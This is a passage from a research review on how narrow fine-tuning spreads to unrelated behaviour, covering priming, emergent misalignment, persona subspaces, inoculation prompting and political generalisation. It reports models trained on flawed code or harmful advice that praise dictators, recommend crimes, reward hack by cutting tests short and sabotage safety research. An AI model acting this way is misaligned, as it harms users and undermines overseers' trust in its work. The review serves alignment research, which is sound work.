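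In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call cases like the banana "confident conflicts". In these cases, the model gives the training word a low probability and also has low entropy, which means that it concentrates its probability on a few words. They first tried skipping every word in the lowest 15% on both measures, which nearly eliminated the decline in general abilities. But the model also learned the new subject less well, so their main method multiplies the training loss on each word by the model's uncertainty at that point. When they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, its average on three general tests fell by 4.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 1.0 with this method. Its average in mathematics was almost the same with both.

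Their results concern forgetting, so they support this explanation of priming only by analogy. In the 2025 study, entropy also predicted priming less reliably than the keyword's probability did.

### Leading up to the surprise

If the keyword's low probability causes the spread to unrelated answers, raising that probability should reduce the spread. Sun and colleagues tried this by having Gemini rewrite texts to introduce a closely related idea, a "stepping stone", before the keyword. One original text described a ripe banana as vermilion. In the rewritten text, "instead of its typical yellow hue", the banana has "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion". Because "red-orange" comes first, "vermilion" is no longer very surprising when the model reaches it.

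One remedy in the table was to rewrite the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, and the other was to discard some of the changes to the weights.

| Median reduction in priming | PaLM 2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with stepping stones | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Discarding the largest 8% of weight changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

The models still learned the original texts. Some of the reduction from rewriting might be due to chance, because texts chosen for their extreme scores tend to score lower the next time. But plain rewrites with the sentences in a new order reduced priming less, so the stepping stones seem to help.

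Sun and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the keyword's low probability causes priming. It is good evidence, but rewriting changes more than that probability. "Vermilion" now follows "more accurately described as", which resembles a prompt about the colour of sand less than the original wording did. Part of the surprise also now comes from "red-orange", but the priming score counts only the keyword, so it would not register if the model began to call sand red-orange. Sun and colleagues suggest that later work include synonyms and related terms.

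A gradual introduction might work because the rewritten sentence splits one large conflict into smaller ones. In Nishi and colleagues' rings of items, small contradictions did far less damage than large ones. It may also help that the model already knows the last step, from red-orange to vermilion, from pretraining, and that the sentence mentions that bananas are normally yellow, which presents the vermilion banana as an exception. The introduction is gradual in meaning rather than in time. Just spacing out the original text, with up to 50 minibatches between showings, did not remove the link between surprise and priming.

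Diao and colleagues' method would instead largely ignore the word "vermilion" in the banana example. That suits a developer who wants to teach mathematics without disturbing anything else, but it would be a poor way to correct a belief the model holds confidently, because the method plays down such corrections. Stepping stones reduce the conflict and still teach the new claim.

Sun and colleagues also tried adding texts about the consequences of each odd claim, but this reduced priming less than the stepping stones did. Judging from children's ideas about the Earth, spelling out consequences should help a learner revise an old concept. But the consequences given for the banana claim are disarray in colour theory and hasty revisions to textbooks. The text doesn't mention that lemons are still yellow, which the model would need to learn to limit the lesson to bananas.

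### Discarding the largest changes

The second remedy adjusts the weights instead of the text. After the 20 training steps, Sun and colleagues undid the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. The model still remembered the text, and undoing these changes did not make it worse at predicting Wikipedia. Undoing only the largest 4% had a mild effect.

Sun and colleagues found this by accident. People who prune changes to a model usually keep the largest ones, and when Sun and colleagues kept only the top 15%, the model retained both the text and the priming. When they kept a lower slice instead, the model still retained the text but showed much less priming. It isn't clear why the smaller changes cause less priming.

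The 2024 study used the opposite method to erase false facts that somebody might have planted in the training data. Every 500 steps, Sun and colleagues kept only the largest 15% of the changes. PaLM 8B then learned its main task almost as well as before but could hardly predict any of the absurd fact's keywords. Both methods could work if the largest changes came from different sources in the two studies. In the 2024 runs, the absurd fact appeared only occasionally, so the main task probably produced most of the large changes. In the 2025 runs, the odd text was in every minibatch and probably produced many of them.

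### Over-extension, interference or both

Priming is clearly over-extension, because the text gave the model no reason to call sand vermilion. It is harder to tell whether priming also involves interference. Probabilities add up to 100%, so any gain for "vermilion" lowers the probability of other colours, even if the model still stores the right one. The reply about polluted water suggests that the model does still store it, since "muddy brown" came first. With sand, "vermilion" replaced the old answer, but the priming score can't show whether the model had lost the association with grey or "vermilion" was just stronger. Checking whether grey returns after the pruning would help distinguish these possibilities.

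There is some evidence against widespread damage. In the 2024 study, the weight changes from learning an absurd fact were almost perpendicular to those from the main task, with a cosine similarity of 0.003, compared with 0.88 between two successive blocks of training on the same fact. Learning the fact therefore did little to disturb the main task, though it could still have damaged particular older facts about mammals.

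Larger numbers of contradictory facts cause severe interference. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, taught GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. When the later facts were entirely new, the models kept most of the earlier ones. When the later facts contradicted what the models had learned, they lost much of their earlier knowledge, including facts unrelated to the contradictions. Contradictory facts took twice as many passes to learn, but longer training doesn't seem to explain the damage, because Clemente and colleagues found the same damage with low-rank adapters, for which they kept the training settings fixed.

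Clemente and colleagues also tried training only the neurons that earlier learning had used least. This protected old knowledge when the new facts didn't contradict it, but when they did, no choice of neurons protected it well. People can keep a surprising event apart from their general knowledge. The researchers point out that people who learned Pluto was no longer a planet still remembered that it used to be called one. Their models had no comparable way to keep the old fact and mark it as out of date.

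## Training on harmful advice and the broad misbehaviour that follows

The passage about joy and vermilion mainly changed a model's answers about colours. Examples of bad behaviour can have a much wider effect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant writes code with a security flaw, without warning the user. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

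How often the misbehaviour appears depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Another language model usually rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. Many researchers count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

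Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code and changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on security. These models learned to write the same code, but the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared.

Later experiments also produced broad misbehaviour by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and dangerous suggestions about sport, and one did so using only odd tastes in art and music. The advice can be fairly mild. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, quote a medical example where the assistant wrongly tells someone that a new exercise routine and supplements rule out giving blood for at least six months.

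### Two explanations for the breadth

Nadaf compares two explanations. In the first, the training examples are evidence about who is speaking. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of author, and an author who is reckless in one field tends to be reckless in others. A model that has learned this can predict flawed code better by representing the assistant as a worse character, or persona. Its answers on other subjects then change too, because it uses the same representation for all of them. People do something similar when they use a schema to fill in missing details.

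A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the user's request would matter. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds that the speaker is malicious:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{example})}{P(\text{helpful}\mid\text{example})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}\times\frac{P(\text{example}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{example}\mid\text{helpful})}$$

Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would put a flaw in half its programs, and a helpful one in 1% of them. One flawed program raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for a flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply one, so the probability stays at 1%. Lowering the loss can push a model in the same direction, although gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation.

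In the second explanation, training changes whichever weights help the model write flawed code, and the model infers nothing about the speaker. Some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour, so the broad misbehaviour is a by-product. Fine-tuning on the invented city of Bergadena damaged a model's knowledge of real cities in much the same way.

If the model infers that the speaker has a bad character, the link between flawed code and other misbehaviour should exist before fine-tuning, and training without access to the concept of a bad speaker should not produce broad misbehaviour. Spreading the same amount of bad data over several fields should also make the misbehaviour worse, because bad advice on medicine, money and sport is stronger evidence of a bad character than bad advice on medicine alone. If the breadth of the misbehaviour is a by-product, there is no reason to expect any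 of these results.

Examples of bad financial advice fit two lessons equally well, so a model trained on them could learn to give bad advice in general or only about money. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

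Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with many schedules for varying the size of the training steps. Among runs that fitted the advice equally well, none behaved much better elsewhere than the others. The biggest difference on the largest sets of test questions was about four points out of 100. If the model already had a concept of a bad speaker, that would explain why the general solution is so easy to reach, but this ease doesn't prove that the concept exists.

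### A subspace for reckless speakers

Nadaf looked for the concept in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it on anything harmful. The model first wrote a reply under neutral instructions. It then read that reply twice, once after instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after instructions that described them as cautious. The reply was the same both times, so any difference in the activations over its words came from the instructions. From many such differences, Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space for each of four fields, including code and sport.

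The four subspaces overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random subspaces of the same size. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across fields, but only 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the one for style. This suggests that the persona subspaces captured more than a reckless tone.

To remove a subspace from a vector of activations $h$, a program subtracts the part of $h$ that lies in it. To add a concept, the program adds a multiple of a direction $v$:

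$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - UU^\top h \qquad\qquad h_{\text{added}} = h + \alpha v$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Nadaf removed the subspace at every step of fine-tuning on harmful advice. In a separate test, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model while the model wrote its answers.

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
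|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. At the highest strength in the table, adding the vector from the subspace made the model behave worse than the fine-tuned one, while at least 98% of its answers were still coherent. Nadaf extracted the subspace before any harmful training, so that training can't have created it.

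The subspace seems to matter more for learning the misbehaviour than for expressing it afterwards. Misalignment fell by about a third when the subspace was removed only while an already fine-tuned model wrote its answers. In other runs, Nadaf let the model use the subspace in its activations but stopped certain weights from changing along it, which made no difference (26.6% against 26.7%). Training apparently relied on the concept but stored the new behaviour elsewhere.

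This is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning reuses an existing concept, but removing the subspace also stopped the model learning the bad advice it was supposed to learn. In the training field, the share of answers that followed the harmful pattern fell from 90% to zero. Perhaps giving reckless advice in one field is part of what the subspace represents. Or the model may have lost the ability to represent any bad character, a possibility Nadaf didn't test. The subspace also overlaps with a direction that represents the model's normal role as an assistant. Removing only the part unrelated to that direction still prevented all misalignment, so the overlap doesn't explain the result.

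Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast that inspired the inference explanation. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of the model's free answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the same code with educational requests. Any difference was therefore in the opposite direction to the original one.

A more sensitive measure did show a difference in the expected direction. It compares the log-probabilities of a misaligned answer $a^+$ and an aligned answer $a^-$ to the same question $q$, averaged over many questions:

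$$\mathcal{M} = \text{average}\left[\log P(a^+\mid q) - \log P(a^-\mid q)\right]$$

Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change $\mathcal{M}$. The step on insecure code raised it more than the step on the educational version for 69% of the groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the rise common to both. A step on friendly chat also raised $\mathcal{M}$. Much of the early rise is therefore a general drift that has little to do with bad speakers, so the by-product explanation could still be partly right.

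The prediction about several fields has only weak support. Training on bad data from four fields gave 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4% for the same amount of bad data from a single field, but chance could explain the difference. Misaligned answers gained more probability than Nadaf expected from adding four separately trained adapters, but this result reversed when the measure also included the aligned answers.

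All these results come from a single model with 14 billion parameters. It had already been post-trained to behave as an assistant, so the results can't show whether the subspace came from pretraining or post-training.

### Villains, mockery and the form of an answer

Evidence from other models suggests that fine-tuning uses several related concepts. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features, each tending to respond to one kind of content. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to talk an assistant out of its rules. It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity.

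Vetter and colleagues then added candidate features to models that had trained only on good advice. About a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Adding it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning of the same model. Features picked at random had almost no effect. The kind of misbehaviour varied with the feature. In Gemma 2, one produced declarations of world domination and another produced lectures on how men and women should behave.

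They searched a million web pages to find out where such features might come from, using the pages as a stand-in for pretraining data that the developers had not published. The features responded most strongly to pages about fictional villains, domination and manipulation, and to mockery and cynical criticism on many subjects. This suggests that the features came from similar pages in the pretraining data but doesn't establish it, because a feature can respond to a kind of page it didn't come from.

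Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, although it might be expected to if they contain the relevant concept. Vetter and colleagues paired 1,000 pages with suitable user requests and tidied the text. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. After training on these, 10.4% of answers were misaligned and under 10% were incoherent. Training on questions and answers based on random pages led to about 4% misaligned answers, so the villains contributed to the misalignment.

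Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of assistant. On this reading, an answer to a user's question can imply that the assistant is a villain, but a page about a villain doesn't. Zhang and colleagues provide evidence against the alternative that the misbehaviour comes entirely from some special effect of text written by a language model. They fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site, and the most down-voted answers caused broad misalignment. But the most up-voted answers caused some too, which a concept of bad character does not obviously explain.

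### More misbehaviour close to the training data

Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on harmful data tended to give more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each one lay from the average training question. Across 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. This figure is for the best layer and for scores averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for individual questions would be less accurate. The uneven pattern suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch a model to an evil persona, which might be expected to make it behave badly on every subject.

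Zhang and colleagues found a weaker relationship for individual questions in two Qwen models. A statistical model using only activations recorded before the harmful training explained 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores. Both results are consistent with the role of similarity in Ren's formula.

The form of the training data matters as well as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as short programs, and also compared insecure code with the same lesson written as advice. In both comparisons, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on ordinary questions. The inference explanation does not easily account for this, since a bad recommendation reflects equally badly on its author in either format. The result is easier to explain if the lesson transfers best to questions that resemble the training questions.

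They also challenge the idea that all emergent misalignment uses one direction. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions that distinguished misaligned answers were similar after medical and financial training (cosine similarity 0.77), but almost perpendicular after medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). In the medical model, removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction increased them to 15.3%. Nadaf found a strongly shared direction among three fine-tuned models, but all three had been trained on advice, so the two results are compatible.

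Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting an evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers did not vary consistently with the questions' distance from the training data. This rules out a change of character that applies equally to all questions, but fine-tuning could still make a persona concept more active for some questions than for others. An instruction to be evil applies equally to every question, whereas training examples about investments are stronger evidence that the model should be reckless about money than about poetry.

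### Telling the model that the behaviour is allowed

The educational version of the code suggests a remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt, an instruction before the user's message, to every training example. They use it to request the trait they don't want the model to learn, then leave it out after training. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts, the model later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

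Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training, on three different datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking prompt that only mentioned writing code for users did not help.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Rewriting the vermilion passages to lead up to the surprising word may have worked for the same reason. In another of their tests, a prompt whose meaning depended on an invented association worked only after earlier fine-tuning had taught the model that association. The remedy therefore depends on what the model already understands, as the inference explanation predicts.

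Presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable in the prompt also seems to reduce broad misalignment in reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before any of the tests have run. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in November 2025 that models that learned reward hacking on realistic programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious people. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt presenting the hacking as acceptable cut the broad misalignment in that study by 75–90%. Ordinary safety training made the models behave well in chat, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests in which they acted as agents.

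In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the benefit of inoculation prompting by training Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. A replication by Satvik Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, so whether the prompt helps may depend on the model or the training tasks.

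Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke raise a more basic objection, arguing that the model may learn to misbehave when the special prompt is present. If so, tests without the prompt would make the remedy look better than it is. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by adding cues from the training data to ordinary questions, and found the same problem with other remedies.

| Training | Misaligned on ordinary questions | Misaligned with cues from training |
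|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code, 10% friendly chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 friendly chats | near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code for educational purposes | near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first two rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer inside Python code. In the third, the user said they were preparing a class and had legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same educational wording, so the wording alone wasn't responsible.

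The result of the educational control, which gives an innocent reason for the flawed code, depends on the model. GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with educational cues, so the original explanation still works reasonably well for it. In GPT-4.1, the innocent reason did not fully prevent broad misalignment.

A model can also adopt a trained persona in response to a prompt that forbids it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 personal facts matching Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The model almost never gave its name as Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. It often did so even when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Training seems to have tied the persona partly to the prompt's wording and not only to its meaning.

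MacDiarmid and colleagues' training may have reduced this problem because their models learned from answers they had generated themselves and wrote out their reasoning first. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with deliberately wrong trivia answers, learning from its own answers reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment under the training prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. Adding reasoning to another model's training data reduced that model's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. But MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the training prompt, so the reported 75–90% reduction doesn't address Riché and Warncke's objection.

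Before reinforcement learning began, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, held to this view when challenged, and approved more of its own hacked answers. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with the documents had combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them.

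The model resembled the children who said that the Earth was round but pictured flat ground inside it. It could repeat and defend the new description of reward hacking, but its later learning still seemed to follow the old association with bad behaviour. Other documents described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences, which was a link the model did not already have. After training on these, learning to hack did make its moral reasoning more consequentialist. Synthetic documents may therefore add a new association more easily than they override an old one. Jose and Stastny used one model and far less text than pretraining does, so a larger or better-designed collection might still override the old association.

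### Damage to the ability to play a character

Fine-tuning may damage a concept even when it reuses it. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also weakens a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. They asked models from four families to play 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values as each one. The models answered every item ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5.

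Models trained on insecure code gave extreme answers far more often. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. The characters' consistency, which Costa and Vicente measure as one divided by the average spread of repeated answers, fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of this loss was not caused by harmful content.

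General confusion probably did not cause the extreme answers. Scores on a broad knowledge test did not clearly fall in any of the four families. The version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code also got all 300 answers right on a task that used the same answer format but only required looking up numbers in a table, with no character to play.

In one model, Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente also measured how many directions the activations for 1,000 characters occupied. Their measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_i$ along perpendicular directions:

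$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is 4 if four directions have equal variance, and about 1.06 if one has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave it unchanged. At the last layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about seven percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference was only half a point. This is evidence of some damage, but the effect is small and comes from one training run of each kind.

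A model's earlier knowledge of how to behave well mostly survives training on harmful advice. After Gemma 2's medical training, Vetter and colleagues reduced its misalignment from 27.5% to 1.3% by strengthening a single feature for polite uncertainty. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model still had its normal standards, because it answered ordinary questions without any misalignment and did as well as before on a test of truthfulness, but it sometimes gave harmful answers to questions about fishing or the sea.

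On balance, emergent misalignment seems to reuse existing concepts and damage them somewhat. The model learns the narrow behaviour but treats it as typical of a kind of speaker it already represents, so it also adopts that speaker's other traits, which the training data did not call for. In schema terms this is assimilation, and the resulting error is over-extension. The evidence is strongest for harmful advice and weaker for insecure code, because Nadaf could not reproduce the educational contrast in free answers and Li and colleagues found that misalignment from code used a different direction. Costa and Vicente's results make it plausible that this reuse also makes the concepts cruder, but no experiment has shown that the damage causes the misbehaviour.

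## Economics answers and single values that shift other opinions

Developers rarely train a model on flawed code or poisonous recipes, but they often train one to reason like members of a profession or to strengthen a trait such as honesty or warmth. Harmless data of this kind can also change a model's answers on subjects the data never mentions.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned three copies of GPT-4.1, each on a different set of answers to the same 200 technical questions about economics. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote one answer from a right-leaning school of economics, one from a left-leaning school and one that balanced the two. On what to tax, for example, the right-leaning answer is that taxes on capital discourage investment, and the left-leaning answer is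 that capital is concentrated among the rich and should be taxed. The answers are in dry academic prose. The researchers told Claude to leave out parties, politicians and culture-war topics, and they checked that the answers were factually defensible.

The researchers also wrote 100 short questions about musical taste, such as "Do you prefer country music or hip-hop?" In one set of answers, the speaker prefers country music, which they expected to suggest an American conservative. In the other, the speaker prefers hip-hop, pop and indie music.

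Graham and colleagues call the spread of a political leaning from a narrow subject to other subjects ideological generalisation. They measure its breadth by having GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). For a question $p$, the shift is

$$\Delta(p) = \bar{s}(p, m_{\text{fine-tuned}}) - \bar{s}(p, m_{\text{original}})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is a model's average score over repeated answers. A subject counts towards breadth if the average shift across its questions differs significantly from zero.

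| Subject of the test questions | Right-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Consumer preferences | −0.18 | −0.01 | +0.16 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| Hobbies and practical skills | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

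The last row is a control, with questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Both slanted models shifted in the expected direction on each of ten political and cultural subjects, including the first three in the table. The average shift was 0.20.

These scores may overstate how political the change was. The judge's instructions class free markets and individual responsibility as right-leaning, and regulation and collective solutions as left-leaning, so a model that had only learned to analyse crime in terms of incentives would score as more right-leaning. But results were similar in a test without a judge, where the models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The original GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time, compared with 42% after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers, 59% after balanced answers and 86% after left-leaning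 answers.

Graham and colleagues suggest that the balanced answers moved the model to the right because even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual views. But the answers may simply have taught the model to be more even-handed. GPT-4.1 started slightly left of centre, with an average score of about 0.58 on the ten subjects, and the balanced answers lowered this by only 0.05.

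### Extreme answers and the balanced control

The researchers also gave the models 85 prompts designed to bring out hard-right views, such as race science, and 85 for hard-left views, such as support for revolutionary violence. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The models also took the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with an economic scale and a social scale. Negative scores are left-wing on the economic scale and libertarian on the social one.

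| Training | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts | Economic scale | Social scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 | −8.4 | −8.1 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | −4.0 | −6.6 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | −10.0 | −9.5 |
| Right-coded music | 0.65 | 0.30 | +3.4 | +6.1 |
| Left-coded music | 0.28 | 0.40 | −9.6 | −8.8 |

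After training on right-leaning economics answers, the model's score on hard-right prompts tripled, but it rose just as much after training on balanced ones. The right-leaning content therefore can't explain the rise, or why the same model became more extreme on hard-left prompts. The cause is more likely the form of the training answers, which address every question at length in a detached academic tone. Pletenev and colleagues' model similarly stopped declining questions after training on examples that always gave an answer.

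The music result is stronger evidence of a political shift. There was no balanced version, but both sets of answers were to the same questions. The model trained on right-coded tastes scored 0.65 on hard-right prompts, compared with 0.28 for the other model. It also moved from the libertarian to the authoritarian half of the social scale, although its training data contained no politics. When asked about Jewish people, it repeated a false claim about how many seats they hold in Congress.

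None of this training noticeably damaged the models' general abilities. Every economics and music model scored within one percentage point of the original model on a test of school mathematics.

### Prompting with the same examples

Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting to find out how much of the spread depends on changing the weights. They gave the original model five training examples in its prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. Amplification is the difference between the shift from fine-tuning and the shift from this prompt.

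| | Shift on new economics questions | Average shift on the ten other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning examples in the prompt | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Right-leaning fine-tuning | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| Left-leaning examples in the prompt | +0.17 | about +0.15 |
| Left-leaning fine-tuning | +0.24 | +0.20 |

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so if five answers about economics in the prompt move the model's answers about prisons to the left, the model must already have associated the two before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may strengthen that association or make the model rely on it by default, but it does not have to create it.

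This argument works well for the left-leaning examples, which produced about three-quarters of the fine-tuned shift when placed in the prompt, while the right-leaning examples produced almost none of it. One possible reason is that examples in the prompt push GPT-4.1 to the left whatever their slant. Examples from a snobbish lover of classical music moved it left by about 0.11 on the same subjects. Comparing the two economics prompts removes any common push. The model's answers on the other subjects differ by about 0.16 between the prompts, in the expected direction, compared with 0.40 between the two fine-tuned models. On that comparison, the association existed before fine-tuning, which made its effect about two and a half times as large.

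The prompt also included an instruction to apply the model's perspective to other topics, which the fine-tuning data lacked. So the comparison shows that GPT-4.1 had learned which opinions go together, but not that it would have extended them to other topics without being told to. Separate evidence for the first point comes from six models from six companies, which labelled the music answers and the forced-choice options as left- or right-leaning without seeing the researchers' labels, and matched those labels 92% of the time.

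A prompt that has no effect is weaker evidence, because safety training may stop a model from acting on an association it has. Examples of insecure code in a prompt did not make GPT-4.1 misbehave, yet Nadaf found a concept of reckless speakers in another model before any harmful training.

### A second model and neutral data

In Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, the shifts were smaller. They averaged +0.09 after left-leaning economics answers, −0.04 after right-leaning ones and −0.06 after balanced ones, so the balanced answers moved the model further right than the right-leaning ones did. The replication therefore supports a difference between left- and right-leaning data, but not a separate effect of right-leaning content. In a forced-choice test, the right-leaning data had a larger effect than the balanced data, but the right-leaning option apparently always came first,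 and that order had exaggerated the rightward shifts in GPT-4.1.

Graham and colleagues also mixed each set of economics answers with an equal number of neutral ones, taken from GPT-4.1's responses to everyday and programming questions. The left-leaning shift shrank by about half, to +0.10, and remained significant on all ten subjects. The right-leaning shift shrank to −0.02 and remained significant on only two, the environment and science. The researchers attribute the difference to the neutral answers reinforcing GPT-4.1's usual behaviour, which is slightly left of centre.

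Old examples should protect a model's other opinions best when they resemble the new material, and answers about programming have little in common with opinions about crime. Training on GPT-4.1's original answers to questions about crime and the environment might have prevented more of the spread, and it would test whether the model can hold right-leaning views on economics alone.

The effect also occurs with text that wasn't written by a language model. Training on questions and answers published by American think tanks moved GPT-4.1 by −0.07 or +0.11, depending on the think tanks' politics. But those texts were openly political, and the left-leaning ones covered some of the topics in the test.

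### Training towards one value at a time

In the economics experiments, a political outlook had to emerge from answers about something else. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) instead trained models towards a single named value, a method they call value induction. They define a value as a trait that a model can express in its writing. Their 15 values include honesty, fairness, empathy and humour, as well as deception and violence, which they added to study safety.

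They started with four public preference datasets and had a Mistral model list the values expressed in every answer. For each of the 15 values, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and marked that answer as preferred, reversing the original preference where necessary. They then used DPO to train eight open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families. Three of these had only been pretrained, and the other five had also had some post-training.

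The datasets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy, so a difference between two values may reflect only the amount of data. But size was not decisive, since justice appeared in about half of the answers after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% after training on 15,758. The test prompts asked for writing about political issues, where justice is easier to express than curiosity. Label quality also varied. Human annotators confirmed the intended value in an average of 77% of the answers they checked, but in only 38% for empathy.

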